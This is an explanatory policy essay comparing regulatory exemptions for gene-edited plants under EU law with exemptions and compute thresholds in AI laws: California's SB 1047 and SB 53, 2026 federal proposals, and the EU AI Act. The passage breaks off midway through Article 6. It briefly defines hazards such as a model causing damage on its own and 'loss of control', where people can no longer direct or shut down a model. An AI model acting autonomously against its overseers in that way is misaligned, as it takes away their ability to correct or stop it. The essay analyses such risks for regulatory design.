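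Under EU law, a plant with a single edited DNA letter needed the same authorisation as a transgenic plant, while a plant with thousands of random mutations from radiation needed none. In 2021 a European Commission study concluded that the law was unfit for plants with such small edits. In July 2023 the Commission proposed splitting edited plants into two categories.

Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026). The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules, according to the European Commission.

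### The category 1 test

Category 1 is the short route, and the test is almost entirely about DNA. A plant can contain the following changes:

- Substitutions or insertions of up to 20 nucleotides each, and deletions of any length. Each protein-coding sequence can have no more than three of these changes.
- Longer insertions or replacements, if the DNA is an unbroken stretch from the breeders' gene pool, meaning the crop and any species it can cross with, even with laboratory help.
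- Stretches of the plant's own DNA that the developer has reversed or moved.

The longer insertions, replacements and rearrangements must not interrupt any of the plant's own genes, unless the result already exists in the gene pool. This rule exists because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found that rearranged genes could create new hazards. The plant also must not contain foreign DNA left over from the editing.

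A plant can have up to 20 changes in total for each basic set of chromosomes. A tomato has two sets, so it can have 40 changes, while bread wheat has six and can have 120. The 2023 proposal allowed 20 per plant regardless of the number of sets. In 2018 Sánchez-León and colleagues reported a low-gluten wheat line with mutations in 35 of the 45 genes they identified for one group of gluten proteins. Even at one change per gene, this line would have exceeded the 2023 limit, but it could fit within the new one.

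A plant is excluded if it has herbicide tolerance, which can encourage farmers to spray more and lead to resistant weeds, or if it makes a known insecticide, which may also kill pollinators. According to The Brussels Times, lawmakers added these exclusions at Parliament's request. They apply only to traits that the developer intends to create, so a plant that becomes tolerant as an unintended side effect would not clearly be excluded. The developer signs a declaration and provides evidence linking each edit to its intended effect.

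The developer cannot self-certify the plant. Before a field trial, the authority in one EU member state checks the DNA evidence within 30 working days. The Commission and other member states then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the authority issues its decision within another ten working days, so the process takes about 11 weeks from the application. If someone objects, the Commission decides after consulting EFSA. A company that skips European field trials applies to EFSA instead, and the Commission decides. In both cases officials check only whether the plant meets the criteria and do not assess its risks.

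Afterwards, the plant is subject to the same food, seed and environmental laws as any other. Food from it may still need a safety assessment as a "novel food" if its composition has changed significantly. Seed packets must carry the label "NGT-1", and the plant appears in a public database. Organic farmers may not use it, though they are not penalised for unavoidable traces.

The cap on changes does not apply to a plant's descendants. If a breeder crosses two category 1 plants, the offspring stay in category 1 without another check. Crossing two tomatoes that each have 20 changes per chromosome set, none of them shared, could therefore produce a line with 40. A company that made all 40 changes directly in one plant would have to go through full review.

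### What category 2 still requires

Edited plants that fail the test go into category 2. They need authorisation, a risk assessment, a detection method, tracing through the supply chain and GMO labels on products. Member states may ban their cultivation. Transgenic plants stay under the older GMO law.

The law makes full review somewhat lighter for category 2 plants. Every developer must describe the original plant and the changes to its DNA, and estimate how likely and serious any harm would be. Developers must study toxicity, allergies or effects on insects only if there is a specific reason to suspect a problem. Regulators can waive environmental monitoring if they have good grounds. An authorisation normally becomes permanent at its first renewal. Plants with useful traits such as drought tolerance can get a faster assessment, unless they also tolerate herbicides.

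### Do more or larger edits mean more risk?

In late 2023, France's food safety agency, ANSES, questioned the scientific basis for the proposed test's limits on the size and number of changes, and argued that the potential risks of category 1 plants also needed attention. In a longer report in early 2024, it recommended assessing edited plants case by case and monitoring them after sale. It was concerned about unexpected changes in composition that could make food toxic or allergenic, and about edited genes spreading to wild relatives.

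Parliament asked EFSA to respond. In July 2024 EFSA concluded that natural mutation or mutation breeding had already produced plants with the same types and numbers of genetic changes. It therefore considered category 1 plants equivalent to conventional ones in their genetic changes and potential risks. In its earlier work, it had found no additional hazards from the new techniques.

Natural mutation rates support EFSA's point about numbers. Biologists have measured about seven new mutations per billion DNA letters per generation in thale cress, a small weed often studied in laboratories. At that rate, a tomato plant, with about 1.8 billion letters across its two chromosome sets, would have about 13 new mutations, and a bread wheat plant would have more than 200.

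But most random mutations have no effect, whereas developers choose edits for their effects, so 20 edits could alter a plant's chemistry even if 20 random mutations might not. Mutation breeders also select for useful effects, but combining them is much harder. Suppose a breeder crosses a plant that has 20 chosen changes with one that has none. If plants inherit each change independently, only about one in 1.1 trillion second-generation plants would have all 20 on both copies of their chromosomes. A breeder could combine them over many generations, but the difficulty weakens the claim that conventional breeding "could" produce the same plant.

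EFSA and ANSES were partly answering different questions. EFSA showed that breeders already produce changes of this kind and number, while ANSES wanted to know what the changes do. The limits probably screen out some unusual plants, but they are a poor guide to which of the remaining plants are dangerous, because changing a single DNA letter can have a larger effect than a long deletion. Under the new law, regulators consider the function of the changed DNA when they assess a category 2 plant, but not when they decide whether a plant needs assessing.

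### One tomato through both systems

Suppose a company wants a tomato that resists mildew. It uses *Agrobacterium* to deliver the editing tool, deletes 30 nucleotides from a tomato gene that the fungus needs, and then breeds out the bacterium's DNA.

Under USDA's 2020 rule, the company could have decided for itself that the tomato was exempt and sold it without USDA review. Under the current rules, the tomato could need review because the company used *Agrobacterium*, a plant pest. The company could argue that the finished tomato contains no pest DNA, an argument USDA often accepted before 2020. If the company had instead fired the editing tool into the cells on metal particles, it would have used no plant pest, and the rules would probably not apply, even if the tomato were identical.

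In Europe the tomato currently needs full GMO authorisation. From July 2028 it would qualify for category 1, and the company could get a decision in about 11 weeks and start field trials. The table shows how the outcome changes if the company alters its plans.

| Change to the tomato | US rule, 2020 to 2024 | EU law from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-nucleotide deletion | Exempt | Category 1 |
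| The deletion, plus 12 new nucleotides in another gene | Not exempt as a single change | Category 1 |
| One edited letter that gives tolerance to a herbicide | Exempt | Category 2 |
| The same letter, changed by treating seeds with chemicals | Outside the rule | No GMO review |
| An added gene from a bacterium | Not exempt unless USDA had cleared the same combination | Full GMO review |

The two herbicide-tolerant tomatoes would have the same trait and encourage the same spraying. The EU sends only the edited one to full review, although The Brussels Times describes the new law as regulating plants by their characteristics rather than the process used to create them. The old American rules also treat identical plants differently, depending on how the company delivered the gene-editing tool.

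### Is similarity a sound entry condition?

The best argument for exempting edited plants that are similar to conventional ones is consistency. If regulators let farmers grow a conventional tomato without review, they have little reason to review an identical edited one. But this shows only that the edited tomato adds no extra risk, not that either tomato is safe. In the late 1960s American breeders released the Lenape potato, which they had bred by ordinary crossing, and later withdrew it because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

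In the break-even formula, the argument from similarity means that very few of the exempt products are hazardous. If full review costs $2 million per variety and prevents harm 80% of the time, and one new variety in 10,000 is hazardous, then exempting all of them costs less than reviewing them unless each hazardous variety does more than $25 billion of harm. If one in 100 is hazardous, the break-even harm falls to $250 million. The long record of conventional breeding suggests that the share of hazardous varieties is low.

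The safety record of conventional plants, however, depends on selection and testing as well as DNA. Breeders usually grow a new variety for several seasons and discard plants that look or taste wrong, and Europe also requires official trials of new varieties of major crops. An edited plant that goes through the same selection deserves the same trust. If editing allows a company to skip several seasons, the plant may have conventional DNA but lack the safeguards that made conventional plants safe. Neither the American exemption nor the category 1 test requires such selection or trials.

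Regulators could compare plants' traits instead of their DNA. Canada reviews plants with novel traits however developers produced them, so a herbicide-tolerant plant gets the same review whether a company edited it or bred it. A plant's traits are more closely related to its hazards than its DNA is, but officials have to judge which traits are novel, so developers are less certain whether a plant will be exempt.

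Small differences can also add up over a series of comparisons. Most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States reach the market because the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to an older device, which may itself have qualified by comparison with an earlier one. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the comparisons behind a metal hip implant back through 95 devices and more than 50 years. Its maker had recalled the implant in 2010 because too many failed. Each comparison may have been reasonable, but no one had tested the final design in a clinical trial before it was sold. The same problem could arise if AI developers are allowed to justify exempting each new model by its similarity to an earlier, safer one.

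The European test is open to this kind of drift. Its definition of the breeders' gene pool covers all the genetic information available in a species and its relatives, and does not expressly exclude sequences created by editing. Once farmers grow a category 1 tomato, a developer might argue that its edited genes are part of the pool and copy them into other plants as if they were conventional. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting the pool to plants that existed before a fixed date.

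## US proposals to exempt AI models without hazardous capabilities

An early version of California's SB 1047 would have let AI developers skip most of the bill's safety duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capability. Legislators removed the exemption before passing the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. US laws enacted since then apply to developers based on their revenue and the amount of computation used to train their models, not on whether the models are dangerous.

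### Certifying that a model is harmless

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its output. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* on 7 February 2024. The bill applied mainly to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), roughly ten times as many as any model had used at the time.

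Developers of covered models had to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down, write and follow a safety protocol, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could avoid nearly all of this by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that the model lacked a hazardous capability. The bill defined that as the ability to help someone cause any of the following harms, if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model:

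- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them;
- other threats of comparable severity.

An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

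The developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. This safety margin, which the bill did not quantify, also had to allow for later changes, such as someone giving the model new tools or removing its safeguards.

Legislators then loosened the test. In April they renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, as the marked-up text in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. By 5 June the developer needed only to give "reasonable assurance" that the model was harmless. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) says that reasonable assurance does not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

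The June text also changed what counted as hazardous. A model counted as hazardous if the harm would be much harder to cause without it, assuming people could still use every exempt model. If a developer wrongly exempted a model that gave useful advice on making nerve gas, a second model that gave the same advice might also have qualified for exemption, because it would have added little to what people could already do.

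### Two routes to the exemption

Suppose a company plans a translation model that will take 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $250 million in computing power. Under the June text, the company could claim the exemption before training if it expected the model to be no more capable in general than another exempt model, or than a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. It would send a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

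The comparison in SB 1047 was more robust than the one for American medical devices, where small differences can add up over a chain of comparisons. Under SB 1047 each model had to be no more capable than the one before it, so capability could not increase along the chain. The weakness was that the bill compared "general" capability, and two models can score the same on broad tests even if one was trained on far more virology.

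If the company had no suitable model to compare with, it could put the ordinary protections in place, train the model and then test it. The company had to specify in its safety protocol, in advance, which tests and results would be good enough, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. If the model passed, the company could certify it after training and drop most of the remaining duties.

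A company that made an honest mistake before training could keep its legal protection by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until the company complied. The bill gave no protection for an "unreasonable" exemption, meaning one where the developer had overlooked a danger, or a flaw in its tests, that another developer of a comparable model or a recognised testing body had identified by the time of release. Overlooking a danger that nobody had identified by then did not make an exemption unreasonable, much as the exclusion for polymers that break down did not cover the fluorinated ones.

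The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For the translation model, these limits would be $25 million and $75 million. The February text had applied the same percentages to all development costs except labour.

### Why legislators dropped it

The exemption was removed at a hearing on 18 June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for this in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024).

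The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, argued that developers had to certify a model before training it but could not know what it could do until they had trained it. The Chamber said this "catch-22" would stop companies from training advanced models altogether. In fact, a company that could not certify a model in advance could still train it under the ordinary protections and apply for the exemption afterwards. However, the Chamber had a fair point about certifying before training. Developers often cannot predict which abilities a larger model will acquire, and one that had made an honest mistake would have had to shut down its newly trained model to keep its legal protection.

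The committee also reasoned that the bill treated models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. But a threshold can be a first filter that the exemption then corrects, and the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove "completely harmless". It responded by letting the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027. Changing the threshold affects all models of a given size, while the exemption would have allowed each model to be assessed individually.

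The bill also exempted "derivative" models from most duties, and an exact copy counted as a derivative. A developer could have trained a dangerous model, copied it to another set of computers and treated the copy as exempt. The committee closed this loophole and required every developer of a covered model to assess its risks before release, with outside audits from 2028.

Some supporters of the bill regretted the change. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

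The break-even formula suggests that dropping the route that relied on testing lost little, because the test required experts to modify and probe the model. Suppose full review costs $2 million, the test costs $1.5 million, one covered model in ten is hazardous, and the other figures are the same as in the first example. The exemption is then worthwhile only if a hazardous model's expected harm is less than about $29 million. The bill's definition of hazard started at $500 million, so the chance of a hazardous model causing that much harm would have to be below 6%. If only one covered model in 100 is hazardous, the limit on expected harm rises to about $480 million. Dropping the route that relied on comparison lost more, because that route would have cost far less.

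Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) reports that he cited concerns about which models the bill covered. His veto message argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in high-risk settings. The exemption would have met part of this objection by excluding harmless large models, but it would not have addressed dangerous small ones.

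### A short form for ordinary products

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill for Congress that would have created a federal agency to license the most advanced AI systems. Some systems, such as self-driving cars, fraud detectors and recommendation engines, might cross the bill's thresholds but plainly pose no major security risk. Their developers could have applied for an exemption using a short "fast-track" form.

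Eligibility for the fast track depended mainly on a product's purpose, while the exemption in SB 1047 depended on a model's capabilities. Purpose is much easier to establish, since nobody needs to run experiments to learn that a program for routing lorries cannot design a virus. The form also went to the agency, so officials would at least have known which systems were exempt, as they do under EPA's low-volume exemption but not under its polymer exemption.

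A system's purpose is a poorer guide to its risk when the system is narrow but dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a drug discovery program designed to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to seek them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. An exemption for "drug discovery tools" would have covered the program. The fast track therefore needed an agency able to tell harmless narrow systems from dangerous ones. Congress never took up the bill.

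### Counting operations and revenue

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

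New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also apply to developers based on their compute and revenue. New York's legislature originally based coverage on how much a developer spent on training, but the governor negotiated a revenue test like California's.

None of these laws exempts large models that are harmless. Developers still have to consider whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but their conclusion does not affect whether the law covers them. Small companies are exempt from the heavier duties however dangerous their models are.

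SB 1047 had already moved toward a test that was easier to apply before it lost its exemption. Until June, the bill covered any model expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. Legislators then deleted that clause and added a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million. The new requirement could be checked from financial records, but it would not keep pace with better training methods as the deleted clause would have.

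Counting training operations is practical because a company can estimate the total before training starts and so learn its duties in time to meet them, which addresses the Chamber's complaint. Regulators can check the figure against invoices for computer time. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, so the count is a rough indicator of hazard. A capability test would require a legislature to write into law methods that researchers still dispute. Khan noted in her June 2026 commentary on *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that even the capabilities for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons lack agreed methods of evaluation.

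For a legislature, the count is therefore a rule in Kaplow's sense, while "no hazardous capability" is a standard. There are too few advanced AI models for his argument to favour a rule strongly. The better reason to use a count here is that developers themselves would apply the standard.

### How well the count holds up

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) found training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but thought it worked best in combination with other measures. It was sceptical of general thresholds based on the size of the developer. SB 53 follows the report more closely on compute than on developer size, although it uses revenue only to decide how much to require of companies already above the compute threshold.

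The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Their median forecast was that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year. The Assembly committee had already worried that officials might spend their time on outdated models of 10^26 operations when others were using a thousand times as much.

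A fixed compute threshold also misses more models over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in 27 months, so a model trained with 10^25 operations in the spring of 2026 would match one that took 10^26 at the start of 2024, when SB 1047 appeared. The halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months, so the tenfold fall could take 17 to 47 months.

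Regulators should raise the threshold as the field grows if the purpose is to watch the most advanced models, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if the purpose is to catch every model that could help make a weapon. A law that only tells officials to keep the threshold current leaves them to choose the purpose. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

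A dollar threshold also covers different training runs as computing prices change. Suppose that in 2024 a leading AI chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training and rented for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would have taken 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If the rental price had then fallen by more than 28%, the same run would have cost less than $100 million, and the amended SB 1047 would no longer have covered it. The committee recognised this but left it to the legislature to change the dollar figure.

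Changes after training are another gap. SB 1047 held the original developer responsible for altered versions of its model until someone else had used about 3 × 10^25 operations to train it further. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could make guarantees about a model after that much further training. It compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with OpenAI's statement that as few as 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour. A hundred examples might contain 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as much. The two figures are not directly comparable, since changing a model's tone is easier than teaching it chemistry, but they show that an operation count is a poor guide to what further training might unlock.

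Companies can also aim just below a threshold, as mortgage lenders did at 43%. A developer with a budget of 1.1 × 10^26 operations gives up little by stopping at 0.99 × 10^26, and avoids the duties.

### Proposals from 2026

Three proposals from the summer of 2026 would write these ideas into federal law. OpenAI published a blueprint at the beginning of June but did not define its thresholds. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a framework later that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August.

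| | Training compute | Money condition | How the line changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as amended, June 2024 | Over 10^26 | Computing power costing over $100 million | State office could change the compute figure from 2027 |
| SB 53, in force since 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | State department recommends changes yearly from 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Agency reviews the criteria at least yearly |
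| ARI's proposal | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million on training in the past year | Regulator reviews the compute figure on a fixed cycle |

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of California's and the same as that in the EU's AI Act. The lower threshold is consistent with improved training methods, and the financial condition still keeps the number of covered companies small.

Anthropic and ARI both suggest moving towards criteria based on capabilities. Anthropic writes that a capability threshold "may make sense" over time, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, but it proposes no date or test. ARI goes further, saying that the regulator should in time adopt a workable definition based on capabilities, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models.

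Both 2026 proposals are meant to catch dangerous models below the compute threshold. Neither would restore the SB 1047 exemption, which covered harmless models above the threshold. In terms of the break-even formula, the proposals are meant to reduce wrong exemptions, and they accept needless reviews. That is the right priority if each wrong exemption could cost billions and reviewing a large harmless model costs little compared with the model itself.

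Under Anthropic's proposal, a full review would consist of the developer's own tests, an independent evaluator's published opinion and a risk report every six months. The developer would not need permission for each release. The government could fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models, but only for listed violations, such as a missing report or an assessment that finds a significant risk of catastrophe.

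The framework contains a small safe harbour based on similarity. A developer need not publish a system card, which is a detailed account of a new model, unless the model is materially more capable than any it has released before in one of the four risk areas or its safeguards are materially weaker. Unlike in the chain of exemptions under SB 1047, capabilities can increase from one exempt model to the next. If each model is 5% better than the last and nobody considers 5% material, the tenth is 63% better than the starting point and none of them has needed a card. The six-monthly reports would limit this drift, because they must describe the capabilities of all the developer's models on offer.

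### Evaluation before release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* comes closest to a conventional two-track regime. Once CAISI has the staff and equipment, Congress would require it to evaluate the most capable models before release, and all other models could be released without evaluation. OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for when an updated model needs another evaluation, so that small changes don't require one. At the time, according to Khan, a White House executive order had established only a voluntary process.

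CAISI could recommend safeguards under this plan but could not block a release. If it missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI is busiest, and would prefer a limited extension.

US chemicals law supports her position, since EPA no longer lets companies seeking a low-volume exemption start production just because the agency missed its deadline. But EPA's long delays also show the downside of making developers wait. A compromise would let the developer release the model to a limited number of users while the evaluation continued, much as Guerreiro and colleagues propose. This assumes that withdrawing the model would stop any harm, which is not true of models whose files anyone can download.

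How much this matters depends on CAISI's capacity. Khan says a draft House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implied about $100 million a year for it. She thinks hiring is a bigger problem than computing power, because the people who can run these evaluations can earn far more at the companies they would evaluate.

ARI would rely on government examiners from the start. They would test models and check that each developer's safety plan met federal standards, which the regulator could tighten but not make less safe. An official could halt a dangerous release for 72 hours, and would then need to ask a court to extend the halt. The proposal would replace current practice, in which, it claims, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. If that is right, the United States already has a form of full review, but without entry conditions that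 developers can read in advance.

### Do the thresholds protect large companies?

When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Companies that already employ safety teams and lawyers can take on new duties more easily than rivals that don't.

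Supporters reply that the thresholds give challengers an advantage, because the burden falls on the leading companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that Anthropic's proposed rules would cover. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million of research spending would have no new duties, even if it trained a model with ten times the threshold compute.

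Khan's version of the objection still holds after this reply. A start-up takes on all the duties at once when it reaches the frontier, and their effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 1% of the budget of a company that crossed Anthropic's threshold by spending $1 billion on research, too little to decide whether anyone enters the market. A mandatory evaluation that delayed a release by three months would do far more harm to a start-up with a single product, which would have nothing else to sell in the meantime.

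Protecting small companies also creates a safety risk, because a company that spends $900 million on research and earns little could release a model as dangerous as any competitor's and stay exempt under Anthropic's criteria. A capability threshold would close that gap, but it would also cover small firms with very capable models and remove much of the reply to the critics.

### Safe harbours from lawsuits

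Other American proposals use "safe harbour" to mean protection in court. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI developers who chose to join. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

California's SB 813 originally proposed a similar exchange. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, and had the state oversee the certifiers. Legislators amended the bill several times before Newsom signed it in September 2026.

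Ball's plan is close to the opposite of the exemption in SB 1047. The bill would have let the developer of a harmless model skip the safety analysis, but the developer could still have been sued because the bill expressly left all other legal duties in place. Ball's plan instead protects developers from lawsuits if they submit to analysis. A certificate can therefore be worth most to the developer of a dangerous model, who has the most to fear in court, whereas the SB 1047 exemption was meant only for developers of safe models.

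Liability gives a company a reason to go beyond a fixed list of precautions, and a certificate weakens that reason unless the certifier keeps raising its standards. Ball proposes to address this through competition among certifiers under government supervision. However, developers may choose the least demanding certifier. Anthropic's framework calls this problem "evaluator shopping" and proposes to reduce it by assigning highly rated evaluators at random in important cases.

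Anthropic and ARI both state that complying with the rules they propose should create no safe harbour from liability, and OpenAI opposes "blanket" safe harbours. Khan points out that OpenAI's wording leaves open whether compliance would help developers in practice, since a court could still treat it as evidence that a developer had taken due care.

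## The EU AI Act: presumptions, rebuttals and models similar to safer ones

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on developers of the most advanced AI models and on companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. Unlike the American laws based on training compute, it lets the developer of a large model argue that the extra duties should not apply. A voluntary code lets developers test a model less if it is no more dangerous than one that has already been fully assessed. A company selling AI for a sensitive use can decide for itself that its system's task is too minor for the heavier duties to apply.

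### Arguing against the presumption

The Act's rules for models cover "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

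The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, these duties began on 2 August 2025, the Commission could enforce them only a year later, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

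A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies plan their computing before training starts, so the notice is often due before training ends. Article 52 of the Act lets the developer include in the notice "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics".

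The main evidence in a rebuttal is the model's benchmark scores, or the scores its developer expects based on smaller models. The Commission also advises developers to describe the model's design, size, training data and methods, and the tools it will use. The Commission then decides and gives its reasons, but before refusing it must let the developer respond to a draft. The developer has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

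A developer cannot get its model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission considers that the risk still exists and must be continually managed. The developer's duties also continue while the Commission considers its arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. European platers, by contrast, could keep using chromium trioxide while their application was pending.

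Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations when the leading models take 5 × 10^26. The model is just over the threshold, used about a fortieth of the leaders' compute and scores far below them. This is about as strong a case for exemption as a developer could make. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end the day it tells the developer. If the developer later trains the model further and its scores jump, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

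The test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as they improve. A new model that only equals last year's best might escape the class, while last year's best stays in it, because a developer can raise these arguments only when it notifies the Commission. The test also measures how advanced a model is, not how dangerous it is. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become safer when rivals overtook it. The Commission can still designate such a model on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

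Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. The flexibility helps the Commission keep up with the technology, but a developer planning a training run cannot know how far behind the most advanced models its own will have to be to avoid that classification.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any rebuttal has succeeded. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but does not require it to publish its decisions on rebuttals. If a model that researchers believe took more than 10^25 operations to train were missing from the list, its developer might have rebutted the presumption, or might never have notified the Commission.

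Some developers can avoid the argument because the guidelines treat a model that can only transcribe speech as outside the general-purpose class, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The translation model in the SB 1047 example, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would also be outside the class if it could only translate. Its developer would make that judgement first and would not have to notify anyone, although the Commission could later disagree.

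### Similarly safe or safer models

A developer of a model with systemic risk can show that it meets its duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other adequate means. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity, so a developer that signs the Code may still have to prove that it complies.

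The Code asks for less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It has gone through the Code's full risk assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the Commission's AI Office has a report on it. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared also qualifies.
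- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models and for others whose parameters and other necessary details it can see.
- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must meet three conditions as well:

- Its developer does not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
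- It scores no higher than the reference model on current lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- It has no known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still requires a full assessment before any model is released. If the new model is similarly safe or safer for every risk, the developer can skip repeating that assessment every six months, which the template otherwise requires for the developer's most capable models. After release, the developer also does not have to give outside evaluators access to the model's most capable versions, including ones with few safeguards.

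Suppose a start-up releases its first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It chooses as its reference a model that a larger company has fully assessed and that anyone can download. The reference model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises and scores 62% on virology questions, while the new model solves 31% and scores 60%. The new model is also no better at manipulating people or acting without supervision. But the start-up has given it a tool for running programs on other computers, which the reference model lacks.

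The new model qualifies on the risks of biological weapons and manipulation. The tool probably disqualifies it on cyberattacks and on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model. The start-up can skip outside evaluators for the first two risks, but it has to keep repeating the full assessment. If it removes the tool, the model qualifies on all four risks, and the start-up would avoid repeat assessments at 6, 12 and 18 months over two years on the market. That would save $6 million if each assessment costs $2 million, the cost of full review in the first example.

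The saving is smaller for a large company's minor models, since the six-monthly duty covers only its most capable ones. The minor increases allowed in each comparison could add up over a series of comparisons, as under Anthropic's proposal, but a full assessment before each release limits this. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a new danger, the Code gives developers who relied on it six months to find another reference or do the work they skipped.

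### Minor tasks in sensitive fields

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including marking exams, screening job applications, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets welfare benefits. The Act normally treats a system for one of these uses as "high-risk", so the company that supplies it (the "provider") must manage its risks, check data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight.

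Article 6, in the European Commission's online text, makes an exception for a listed system that "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can use the exception if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of something a person has already done;
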